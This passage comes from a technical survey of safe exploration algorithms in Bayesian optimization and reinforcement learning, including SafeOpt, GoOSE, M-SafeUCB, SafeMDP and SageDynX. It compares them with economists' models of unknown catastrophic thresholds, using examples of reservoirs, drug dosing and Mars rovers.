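The film test used MovieLens, a public collection of ratings from 943 people for 1,682 films. The algorithms recommended films one at a time to users they had not seen before, and a recommendation was unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. For one user, the seed set contained only *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5, the top rating. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above that average. GP-UCB's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was rated below it. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB rarely made an unsafe recommendation, and SafeOpt covered slightly more of the reachable films.

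The medical test used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, from 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set, and their average muscle responses were nearly equal and clearly higher than GP-UCB's.

The synthetic functions came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithm assumes, so this test shows that SafeOpt works when its assumptions hold. The other two tests are better evidence about real data. But in both, most of the safety came from staying inside the certified set, which Safe-UCB also does, and the expanders added only a little.

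### StageOpt and GoOSE

The reservoir's users want more water, but more water means a smaller margin, and a single function can't represent both. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) uses a utility function and one or more separate safety functions. SafeOpt's last step compares the widths of intervals, which makes little sense if, for example, the safety function measures temperature and the utility function measures grip force.

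The StageOpt algorithm avoids the comparison by working in two phases. In the first, it only enlarges the safe set, always trying the most uncertain expander. In the second, it searches the safe set for the best setting, using GP-UCB or any other standard method. The first phase has a bound of nearly the same form as SafeOpt's, and a second theorem covers the search. The two phases can also use different kinds of measurement. For example, a physician can first ask only whether a stimulus is comfortable and measure how well it works later.

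In simulations with one or three safety functions, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The researchers then used it with a tetraplegic patient who was trying to regain grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose stimulation patterns for a 32-electrode array and never chose an unsafe one. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had chosen. The experiment involved one patient, whose grip might also have improved through ten weeks of practice, and StageOpt assumes that a patient's response to a pattern does not change over time.

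Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, object that SafeOpt and StageOpt certify far more than necessary. Suppose the best level of use in the reservoir example is 0.5. The first reading already certifies everything up to 0.6, but StageOpt would still take readings at 0.6, 0.8 and so on before searching for the best level. The waste grows with several variables, because the safe set has a long boundary and most of it is far from the optimum.

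The GoOSE algorithm keeps two sets of settings. The pessimistic set contains those that the lower bounds certify as safe. The optimistic set contains those that could still be certified, based on the upper bounds minus an allowance of ε for measurement error. An ordinary optimizer that does not account for safety proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tries it. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements at safe settings that could help certify the proposal or a setting on the way to it. It continues until the proposal enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic set. If the proposal drops out, the optimizer proposes another setting.

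In the worst case, GoOSE needs about as many measurements as SafeOpt, because an optimizer might propose every setting. In tests on random functions of one and two variables, GoOSE approached the best safe setting faster than SafeOpt or StageOpt, and its advantage was larger with two variables. Turchetta and colleagues used intervals of three standard deviations in these tests instead of the theoretical width.

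GoOSE also works when the learner has to move through a series of states, as a vehicle does. Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover that had to avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees at 16 sites on Mars, with 64 pairs of start and destination. GoOSE needed 30 percent as many measurements to find a first safe route as an earlier algorithm that explored without a goal. A rival method needed 38 percent as many as the earlier algorithm and much less travel, but it isn't guaranteed to find a route where one exists.

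### When more is never safer

None of these algorithms uses the fact that pumping more never makes the reservoir safer. In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) show how much this kind of fact helps. Each action in their problem combines a safety variable s between 0 and 1, such as the dose of a drug, with a variable x that covers everything else, such as the patient's age. An unknown function f(s, x), such as toxicity, never decreases as s increases, and an action is safe if f(s, x) is at most h. The lowest setting, s = 0, is safe for every x. For many cancer drugs, both toxicity and benefit rise with the dose, so the best dose is the highest safe one.

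This problem is the closest in this literature to the economists'. For each x there is a single unknown threshold in s, and the learner wants to get as close to it as possible. As in the economic models, one safe trial at s shows that every lower level is safe too. But a trial also gives a noisy reading of f, and because f is smooth, the learner can infer something about the levels above s.

The algorithm, M-SafeUCB, is simpler than SafeOpt. In each round it does the following:

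1. For each x, find the highest s at which the upper confidence bound on f equals h. If the bound is above h at every s, use s = 0. If it is below h at every s, all levels are safe for this x and it needs no more trials.
2. Among these candidates, try the one with the largest standard deviation.

The algorithm doesn't need a list of expanders. A candidate's upper bound equals the limit, so the true value is either close to the limit or very uncertain. If it is close, the patient gets nearly the highest safe dose. If it is uncertain, the trial provides a lot of information and allows a higher dose next time.

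The same observation leads to a short proof. Write β_t for the number of standard deviations in the interval and σ_t for the standard deviation at the action tried in round t. If the intervals are valid, the upper bound is at most 2β_tσ_t above the true value. A candidate's upper bound is at least h, so

h − f(s_t, x_t) ≤ 2β_tσ_t.

The action in round t has the largest standard deviation of all the candidates, so the same inequality holds for the candidate at every other x. The final estimate of the threshold for a given x is at least as high as every candidate in earlier rounds, and f never decreases in s. The gap between h and f at the final estimate is therefore also at most 2β_tσ_t, for every t. Averaging over T rounds and using a known bound on the sum of the standard deviations gives a gap of at most

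ε = 2β_T · √(8γ_T/T).

For common smooth kernels, ε goes to zero as T grows. So with high probability M-SafeUCB never exceeds the limit and eventually finds the threshold for all values of x at once.

A band of unsafe settings can keep SafeOpt from reaching some of the safe ones, because its setting has no variable that can always be returned to a safe level. If safety is monotonic in one variable, such as dose, and the lowest level of that variable is always safe, no safe action is cut off. For example, if high doses are dangerous for middle-aged patients, an algorithm can still move from young patients to old ones by reducing the dose to zero, changing the age and raising the dose again.

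The bound on ε also does not depend on the number of settings. Losalka and Scarlett criticize SafeOpt's bound because it grows when the same range is divided into a finer grid, even though the problem has not changed. A single accurate measurement should certify a whole neighborhood, however many grid points it contains. They point out that a crude method would have a better guarantee. It would measure every certified setting until its value was known to within ε/2, enlarge the set by the slope rule, and repeat. Their criticism applies more to the proof than to the algorithm, which does far better in practice than its bound suggests. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero and Luis, 2024) removes the grid without assuming monotonicity. Its algorithm works directly on a continuous range and tries the safe settings that should be most informative about the safety of others.

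In a simulated drug trial, Losalka and Scarlett model toxicity as 1/(1 + exp(−5 · dose · age)), with dose between 0 and 1 and age rescaled to run from 0 to 2. They set the toxicity limit at 0.9, so the highest safe dose is 0.44 divided by the rescaled age. That is 0.22 for the oldest patients, and every dose is safe below a rescaled age of 0.44. M-SafeUCB traced this curve closely without giving an unsafe dose. SafeOpt did too when it had the right Lipschitz constant, though across the experiments it could take more than ten times as much computation. M-SafeUCB also tended to stay closest to the limit during the trial. These tests used noise-free measurements, so they show little about how M-SafeUCB handles noisy ones.

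### Counting the losses along the way

SafeOpt and StageOpt guarantee a good final recommendation but nothing about the rewards received before it. Those rewards matter to a patient in a clinical trial and to an economist who adds up payoffs over time. In machine learning, the usual measure is cumulative regret, the total shortfall over all rounds compared with always using the best safe action. An algorithm has sublinear regret if its average shortfall per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

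M-SafeUCB has sublinear regret only because its goal is to be close to the limit. If benefit and danger are separate functions, an algorithm might waste hundreds of trials at the edge of the safe set when the best action lies well inside it.

Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, solve this problem for any smooth benefit function f and a danger function g that increases with s. Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, uses two more constants, L_f and L′_g, to calculate whether exploring further is worthwhile for a given x. For each unit increase in s, f rises by at most L_f and g rises by at least L′_g.

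Suppose that for some x the certified edge is at s = 0.6, where g is at least 0.8, and the limit is 1. If g rises by at least 0.5 per unit of s, it must reach the limit within another 0.4. If the benefit f rises by at most 0.3 per unit, raising s further can safely add at most 0.12 to it. M-SafeOpt adds this 0.12 to the upper bound on f at the edge. If the total is less than the benefit already guaranteed by another action, the algorithm stops expanding the certified range for this x. If no action already in that range could match the guaranteed benefit either, it drops x.

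The regret after T trials is at most of the order

(1 + L_f/L′_g) · (β^g · √(T · γ^g) + β^f · √(T · γ^f)),

where the superscripts show which function each quantity belongs to. The ratio L_f/L′_g converts uncertainty about danger into lost benefit. When g rises slowly, a small error in measuring it leaves a wide range of possible thresholds, and when f rises fast, each part of that range could be valuable. Losalka and Scarlett argue that no algorithm can avoid such conditions in general.

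In a simulated trial of two drugs, where toxicity increased with both doses but efficacy peaked at intermediate ones, M-SafeOpt's average regret fell towards zero. A version of SafeOpt extended to handle separate safety and benefit functions kept returning to poor doses near the safety limit. M-SafeOpt's estimate of that limit stayed wrong wherever higher doses could not have improved efficacy, but this doesn't matter if the only goal is to maximize benefit.

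Unlike the economists' measure, regret weights all trials equally, and the theorem concerns the long run, so an algorithm with sublinear regret may do badly for a long time at the start. Those early losses would matter a great deal to a planner who discounts the future at 5 percent per period.

### Newer guarantees

Recent work has mostly relaxed SafeOpt's assumptions about measurement and safety. Most versions assume that large measurement errors are very rare and that errors are typically the same size at every setting. Radar readings and network delays often violate these assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces them with simulation. Its algorithm draws many errors from a model of the noise and uses the largest as a bound on future errors. For a single function, about 460 draws give 99 percent confidence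 that at most 1 percent of future errors will exceed the bound. The guarantees of safety and near-optimality then extend to heavy-tailed noise and to noise that varies with the setting. The user has to supply the noise model, which is easier for a well-studied sensor than for a patient.

The same algorithm needs no separate Lipschitz constant, and neither does the one in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025). Both derive the slope limit from the bound on f's roughness that the confidence intervals already require. The certificates then depend on one smoothness assumption instead of two, but they still fail if that assumption is wrong. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) raises this objection to the whole family of algorithms.

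Computing time is another obstacle because Gaussian process calculations get slower with every trial. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements and obtains guarantees similar to SafeOpt's. On a simulated robot arm, this version enlarged the safe set faster at first but ended with a smaller one.

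All the guarantees so far concern the average result of a setting. A dose that is safe on average may still harm some patients. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) instead require that the actual harm to each patient, such as toxicity, stay below a limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Like Losalka and Scarlett, they consider a dose between 0 and 1, with zero always safe. Both the average harm and its random variation grow with the dose.

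Suppose the limit on a patient's response is 1, and a full dose produces an average response of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A rule that limits only the average would allow the full dose, but if responses follow a bell curve, about one patient in four would exceed the limit. With δ = 0.05 and each patient's response proportional to the dose, Dragazis and Pacchiano's rule allows only 65 percent of the full dose. Under the same bell curve, fewer than 1 percent of patients would then exceed the limit. That share is below the chosen 5 percent because the rule must also hold for many other kinds of random variation.

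The algorithm needs no seed set, because known bounds on the patients' characteristics and on their effects determine a range of small doses that are safe from the start. When cost and benefit depend linearly on d patient characteristics, its regret grows in proportion to d · √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in general. In tests on synthetic and real data, the algorithm broke the limit much less often than algorithms that control only the average.

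Much of this strength comes from assuming that the response curve is already known. Dividing the observed cost by the known response to the dose gives an estimate of the cost of a full dose. In this model the estimate is equally accurate for any dose above zero, so the learner can locate the limit without approaching it. Real instruments also have errors that do not shrink with the dose, so the learner would find out almost nothing from a very small dose.

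## How does safe reinforcement learning protect the way back?

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, because one trial does not restrict which settings it can try afterward. A rover, by contrast, has to drive to a site to measure the ground there, and can then move only to neighboring sites. Even if a crater's floor is flat, the rover can get stuck there if it can't climb the walls.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions, usually in a Markov decision process. When those actions move the agent between states, it needs a safe way out of each state as well as safety while it is there. People often take this precaution without being told. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, a novice flying a model helicopter lifts off a little, sets it down again, and stays low enough for it to land safely if the motor stops.

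### The chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that someone recalls the agent at an unpredictable moment, perhaps because fuel is running low. Let T be the moment of recall and S_T the agent's state at that moment. An exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the return policy takes the agent from S_T to its home state) ≥ p.

The recall is equally likely at every step, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each time in the Mars experiment below. The probability p covers both randomness in the agent's movements and the agent's uncertainty about the environment, represented by a prior. This makes it more like the economists' chance of ruin than SafeOpt's guarantee. Requiring p = 1 would usually rule out all exploration, since a real machine always has a small chance of breaking.

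The definition is complicated, and Moldovan and Abbeel use counterexamples to show why three simpler ones fail. A list of safe states and actions fails because safety depends on the whole policy. An action with a 10 percent chance of trapping the agent may be acceptable once, but taking it twenty times gives an 88 percent chance of a trap.

The definition requires a single return policy that works in enough of the worlds the agent considers possible. Requiring only that a way home exists in each of those worlds would be too weak. Suppose a canyon has two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but any return policy the agent can choose has only a 50 percent chance of working.

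Replacing the uncertain environment with its average can also make the return look safer than it is. Suppose the way home is a slope that the rover either can always climb or can never climb, with equal probability. Its chance of getting home is one half, because if the first attempt fails, every later attempt will fail too. In the averaged environment, each attempt has a fresh one-half chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying is sure to get home.

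### A stricter rule that computers can handle

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient general method. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C" and asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. The way home has one stage for each clause, and each stage offers a choice of three states, one for each part of the clause. The agent can move on from a state only if that part is true. If the agent considers every choice of true and false for the letters equally likely, it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

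They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It goes back to the averaged environment but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. For action a in state s, the penalty is

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))],

where P(s′) is the uncertain probability of moving to s′ and p(s′) is its average. They prove that the chance of return calculated in this way is never higher than the true one.

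On the slope, the probability of success is either 1 or 0 and averages 0.5. Half of the time it is 0.5 below average, which contributes −0.25 to the correction. The probability of staying put contributes the same amount, so the correction subtracts 0.5 per attempt. If V is the corrected chance of getting home, then V = −0.5 + 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · V, which gives V = 0. The averaged environment gives a chance of 1, and the true chance is 0.5. The correction is safe here but twice as large as necessary, since a penalty of 0.25 per attempt would give exactly 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their experiments.

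The computer first finds the return policy with the highest corrected chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy that visits the most informative places while keeping that chance at the required level. Standard methods solve both problems efficiently, but this approach rules out some safe policies.

The agent repeats both stages after every step and treats its current state as the new home. The required level therefore applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition. If fifty plans each carried the full allowed risk of 2 percent, and these risks were independent, the chance of having a way back throughout would be only about 36 percent.

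### Grid worlds and Mars

In the first experiments, an agent explored a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It could step down any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of adjacent squares. In one grid, there was much more to discover in the east, but the way back crossed an unseen square, and one of that square's five possible heights would block the agent. The true chance of return was 80 percent. The correction doubled the estimated chance of failure to 40 percent, so the agent went east only if the required chance of return was well below 80 percent.

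On random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, the safe explorer usually uncovered more of the map than explorers that ignored safety, because the others soon got stuck. It did so even though a constraint can only shrink the set of available policies.

The second experiment simulated a rover on a real piece of Martian terrain, 2 kilometers by 1 kilometer, divided into 20-meter squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It began with rough height data from a satellite and explored for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the heights, measured as entropy, and how long it took to plan each step.

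| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Relaxing the requirement from 98 to 70 percent let the rover learn almost five times as much. With no requirement, it soon drove into a crater and learned less than half as much as the most cautious version. A rover with the 98 percent requirement calculated from the average environment did as badly as the one with no requirement, which suggests that the third counterexample matters in practice. All the figures come from one patch of terrain.

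### Safe, reachable and returnable

Turchetta and colleagues point out in their paper on GoOSE that Moldovan and Abbeel do not guarantee that their agent will explore everything it safely could. SafeMDP, an algorithm that predates GoOSE, has such a guarantee. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) introduced the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extending SafeOpt to an agent that must travel between states. As in SafeOpt, an unknown safety function must never fall below a limit h, but the agent can measure the function only in its current state. The agent knows in advance where each action leads.

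Let S be the set of states that the agent can already visit safely, and suppose it knows the safety function there to within ε. It can then add the states in

Safe_ε(S) ∩ Reach(S) ∩ Return(Safe_ε(S), S).

Safe_ε(S) contains the states that SafeOpt's slope rule certifies. Reach(S) contains the states the agent can enter from S in one move. Return(Safe_ε(S), S) contains the states from which the agent can get back to S by a path of any length through certified states. The path may include states the agent has never visited.

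A rover might face these four sites:

| Site | Certified | One move away | Certified way back | May the rover go there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crater floor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Far plateau | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Loose scree | No | Yes | No | No |

SafeOpt's rule alone would add the crater floor to the safe set. The rover may be able to add the plateau later, once it has added the sites on the way there. Repeating this step until the set stops growing gives the largest set that any safe explorer with this accuracy could certify.

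In each round, SafeMDP picks the most uncertain state that might enlarge the safe set, drives there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state it visits is safe, and after a bounded number of measurements it has certified every state that can be certified to within ε. This probability applies to the whole expedition, unlike the level in Moldovan and Abbeel's method. The bound has the same form as SafeOpt's. It counts measurements but not the driving between them, which can be long because the most uncertain state may lie on the far side of the safe region.

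The theorem requires a seed set in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A single state is enough if some action keeps the agent there. The theorem also requires knowing in advance where every action leads, which is a much stronger condition. In the Mars experiment, the researchers met it by modeling movement as if the planet were flat, so every move succeeds in the model. Only the safety function accounts for steepness. It applies to moves instead of places because a slope that is safe to descend may be too steep to climb. This approach works if the agent fails only by attempting something unsafe, so it does not cover a rover that slips sideways on sand.

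The test used a 120-by-70-meter area with squares of one meter. The rover could climb up to 30 degrees, and the researchers set the limit at 25 degrees to be cautious. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. Four other strategies did worse:

- A rover that respected the slope limit but ignored the way back soon ended up in a place with no safe path to its next target.
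- A rover that ignored the slope limit drove over the rim of a crater and later attempted an unsafe move.
- A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move.
- A rover that respected both conditions but did not look for states that could enlarge the safe set stayed safe and explored only a small part of the area.

The last comparison is stronger evidence for deliberately enlarging the safe set than the original tests of SafeOpt, where doing so added little. The researchers used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires and had to tune the Gaussian process to the terrain.

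### Stocks that can go down again

In the economists' unknown-threshold model, every level below the threshold can be reached and returned from, and only crossing the threshold is irreversible. The users of a reservoir can cut their pumping to any earlier level, and a planner whose stock of pollution is too high can let it decline. Any safe level therefore also has a safe way out, so SafeMDP's three conditions reduce to the first, that the level is safe.

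A planner that can stay where it is doesn't need to return. Cumulative carbon emissions never go down, but a planner with a carbon budget can stop adding to them. The planner can't stay where it is if the variable has momentum. Suppose catastrophe follows at 2 degrees of warming, the world has reached 1.9, and past emissions will add another 0.2 whatever anyone does. The world hasn't crossed the threshold yet, but no policy can stop it from doing so.

 

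In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained simulated robots on pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a mistake can be undone. In one task, a robot arm pushes objects around a table, and nobody puts back what falls off. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 percent. The paired task has a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge just as often, but no run ended with one out of reach.

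The shelf almost guarantees zero losses, since it catches whatever falls. The result still confirms that irreversibility caused the losses, rather than the difficulty of working near an edge. There were as many falls without the shelf as with it, so the learners did not become more careful when it was absent, though a planner in the economic models would push less hard.

Shaik and Venkataraman also tested a shield, a program that estimates the chance of return and takes over when that chance gets too low. In a navigation task with a small trap, the shield cut the share of trapped robots from 63 percent to zero. With the largest trap, it cut the share only from 93 to 91 percent, although a shield with perfect knowledge still prevented every failure. In the harder settings of the table task, even perfect knowledge didn't help, because the object started near the edge, already sliding outwards,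 and the arm could not get in front of it. The shield predicted the falls very accurately but had no action that would stop them, since a method of this kind has to start from a state where return is still possible.

### When the agent does not know where its actions lead

SafeMDP assumes that the agent's movement is known and predictable. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random movement but assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. Its algorithm admits a state only if some action there might bring the agent closer to the safe set and cannot take it outside the admissible states. It removes states that fail this test and repeats the test on the rest until none fail. In a finite world, an agent that keeps taking such actions is certain to return to the safe set eventually, though it may take a long time.

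In 80 simulated runs, the algorithm controlled a robot that moved as intended only 35 percent of the time and otherwise went diagonally to one side. The robot reached the goal in every run without breaking the safety limit. A version of GoOSE that checked the safety of each intended move broke the limit in 65 percent of runs.

In continuous space, the admissible set is too difficult to track, so Shinde and colleagues drop the guarantee of return and check only that the agent is likely to arrive somewhere safe. Over 425 runs, their method had a violation rate of 6.8 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for GoOSE, and the robot reached its goal in 70 percent of runs. Letting the robot use narrower confidence intervals when it got stuck raised its success rate to 88 percent and its violation rate to 9.9 percent.

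*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies continuous movement that the agent has to learn from scratch, in a single run with no resets. Its algorithm, SageDynX, keeps a set of all the models of movement that fit the data so far. It carries out a plan only if the plan respects the limits and ends in a region known to be safe under every one of these models. Among such plans, it looks for one that would lead somewhere informative under at least one model. The agent gets the measurement it wanted if the system follows the predicted path, and learns where the model was wrong if the system strays far from it. The agent always has a route back, but rarely has to take it because it can make a new plan on the way.

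With high probability, SageDynX never breaks the limits, and in finite time it finds a policy close to the best one that can be reached safely. The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent knows the limits, such as the edges of a racetrack. SafeMDP's agent has the opposite problem, since it knows how it moves and has to discover the limits.
- Random disturbances have a known maximum size, and the agent knows a bound on how rough the unknown dynamics are.
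- The agent starts in a region where it can stay forever and get from any point to any other, whichever model is true. For near-optimal rewards, it must also know the dynamics inside this region quite accurately.

The guarantee of good rewards covers only a fixed planning horizon, and it weakens quickly as the horizon lengthens if small differences grow over time. If a difference can grow by half at each step, errors of 0.001 at each of ten steps can add up to 0.11. In simulations of a racing car and a drone, SageDynX had about a tenth of the cumulative regret of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored before starting the task.

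*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which bounds a model's future errors from the size of its errors on fresh data. The method does not assume predictable movement, a Gaussian process or a Lipschitz constant. Its guarantee is probabilistic and covers a limited number of steps, so it does not by itself ensure that a safe way out remains after the last step.

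An agent with no prior knowledge faces what *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Many guarantees in learning theory avoid the problem by judging an agent only on the states it reaches, so a rover stuck at the bottom of a crater is judged to do well if it acts as well as it can there.

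Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and might never have entered the crater. The agent can ask the mentor what to do and apply the answers to similar situations later. They prove that both its total shortfall and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, even with infinitely many states and no resets, so the agent ends up doing almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. But progress can be very slow when a situation has many features. The bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and 4,096 times as many with five.

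## Where does the correspondence hold, and where does it break?

No published work seems to compare the economists' threshold models with safe exploration in machine learning, apart from a few sentences in Johari and Schmit's paper. The pairings in this table are therefore new analysis, not established results.

| Threshold models | Safe exploration | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest safe level | Certified-safe set | Exact if there is one variable, more is never safer, and a trial shows only whether its own level is safe |
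| First safe level | Safe seed set | Nearly exact |
| Prior cut off at the highest safe level | Confidence bounds | Loose |
| Hazard rate | Lipschitz constant | Loose |
| Interval of resting points | Reachable closure | Loose |
| Loss from crossing | Permitted probability of violation | Convertible in many problems |

Diekert describes the highest safe level as the upper bound of the "safe consumption possibility set". *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) defines a certified-safe set that can have the same upper bound. The method starts with a list of candidate safety rules, discards those that contradict the data, and treats an action as safe only if every remaining rule allows it. For the reservoir, the candidate rules are "safe up to T", one for each value of T. After a safe year at 0.4, the rules with T of at least 0.4 remain. They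 all allow levels up to 0.4, but the rule with T = 0.4 forbids anything higher, so the certified-safe set ends exactly at the highest safe level.

The correspondence weakens when a trial gives information about untried levels. With the sloping gauge, a reading at 0 showed that every level up to 0.6 was safe. A delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe makes a trial less informative, because even a level already tried may turn out to be unsafe. Suppose, in Liski and Salanié's model, that a past step had a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold and that catastrophe follows a crossing after ten years on average. After ten quiet years, the probability that a catastrophe is coming is 8.4 percent, and after twenty it is 3.3 percent. If the limit on this probability is 5 percent, a level can fail the test just after the step and pass it sixteen years later without any new trial.

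Both theories take a safe starting point as given, called the first safe level in the economics and the seed set in machine learning. In both, the starting point can also determine where the search ends, but for different reasons. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, warns that a poorly chosen seed set combined with cautious settings can keep an algorithm from ever exploring beyond it. In the economics, two managers with identical reservoirs who inherit safe levels of 0.6 and 0.9 both stay put because neither thinks a further step is worth the risk. If the reservoirs had sloping gauges, both managers could advance to the threshold.

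In the threshold models, surviving a step rules out the lower thresholds but leaves the relative odds of the remaining ones unchanged. In safe exploration, a new observation updates the confidence bounds and can also change the predictions at untried settings. The hazard rate in the threshold models and the Lipschitz constant in safe exploration both describe the danger just ahead. The hazard rate gives the probability of ruin at each step, while the Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which ruin is impossible.

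The interval of resting points and the reachable closure both describe where the search stops. The interval depends on the payoff. In the small example, changing the payoff from x to the square root of x moved the interval's lower end from 0.513 to about 0.345. The closure ends where the learner can no longer prove that anything further is safe, so no change in the payoff can move it if safety and payoff are separate functions.

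### A gauge that gives no warning

The most serious mismatch concerns information. Suppose the reservoir's gauge shows a margin of 0.9 at every level of use up to 0.9, and any higher level lets the salt in immediately. The threshold is the same as in the earlier gauge example, but the margin now drops suddenly instead of gradually.

The true Lipschitz constant for this margin is infinite, because the margin drops by 0.9 over an arbitrarily short distance. With an infinite constant, SafeOpt's rule permits no step. If the users instead assume a constant of 1.5, as before, they can use the reading at 0 to certify every level up to 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. At 0.6 the gauge still shows 0.9, so they certify another 0.6 and conclude that everything up to 1.2 is safe, even though the cliff is well below 1.2.

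A more cautious constant only postpones the mistake. With a constant of L, each reading adds 0.9/L to the certified range, so k readings certify everything up to 0.9k/L. The certified range passes the cliff once k exceeds L. With a constant of 30, the users could take thirty readings without certifying anything false, but the thirty-first would certify 0.93, which is past the cliff. Sui and colleagues call their task "hopeless" without assumptions about the function, and the assumption that makes it possible is false here.

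In the economists' problem, the gauge gives the same reading at any safe level whether the threshold is just ahead or far away, so by Bayes' rule the reading can't change the relative odds of the remaining thresholds. The planner can still enlarge the set of levels it regards as safe, but only by accepting risk. With a uniform prior and a risk tolerance of 5 percent, levels up to 0.05 qualify at the start, and going to 0.05 uses up the whole tolerance. A learner with a useful gauge can instead enlarge the set by taking measurements.

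Even a short warning would make safe expansion possible, provided the users know how short it is. Suppose the margin falls from 0.9 to zero over the last 0.2 before the threshold. The Lipschitz constant is then 4.5, so each reading of 0.9 certifies another 0.2. The users can reach the threshold, which is at 0.9, after five readings without any risk. If the warning comes only 0.02 before the threshold, the constant is 45 and the steps are a tenth as long. The economists' model is the limiting case in which the warning distance is zero.

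Suppose the planner in the small example has a gauge that reads the margin at x, which is T − x, and assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. The planner spends the first period at 0, the second at two thirds of T, the third at eight ninths of T, and so on. The discounted total is about 18.5T, or 9.27 on average over all possible thresholds. The best plan without a gauge is worth 5.26, and a planner who could see T would get just over 10. The gauge closes more than four fifths of the gap between those two values, and the planner never crosses the threshold. A planner that caps risk at 5 percent could follow the same plan, so the choice between maximising expected value and capping risk would make no difference here.

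### Yes-or-no answers

Machine-learning researchers have studied learners that get only yes-or-no answers about safety. Bennett and colleagues illustrate why this is harder than learning from numerical readings, using a safety function that is a straight line. Noisy numerical readings can determine the safety of nearly every state, but even error-free yes-or-no labels leave every state between the observed safe and unsafe ones in doubt.

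The SABRE algorithm never takes an unsafe action during training. One example is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs. The robot explores using only policies that are certain to be safe, and between runs it asks a person which actions would be safe in the states it has seen. It can stop at the top of the stairs and later ask whether going forward would have been safe.

The reservoir's users can find out whether a level is safe only by trying it, and an unsafe level ruins the reservoir. If a hydrologist could tell them whether any given level was safe, they could halve the range with each question and locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the original range after ten questions. Yes-or-no answers would therefore be enough if the users could get them without risking the reservoir.

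Learners can also learn from yes-or-no feedback if they survive their mistakes. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that a learner who sees only whether damage has occurred can identify all unsafe actions in finite expected time. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), a four-legged robot learns to jump. A successful jump yields a measurement, but a failed one shows only that the robot failed. Reducing both outcomes to yes or no would discard how well each successful jump met the constraint. For a reservoir that can fail only once, only this kind of information, gathered before any failure, can help.

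### What a 5 percent cap costs

The two literatures also have different objectives, and the small example shows how much this can matter. For a planner who starts at 0, the earlier formula for the value of jumping to x and staying there simplifies to 20x − 19x², which peaks at 5.26 when x is 0.526. Suppose a rule caps the total probability of crossing the threshold at 5 percent. With a uniform prior, the probability of crossing on the way to x is x, so the planner can go no further than 0.05, where the plan is worth about 0.95.

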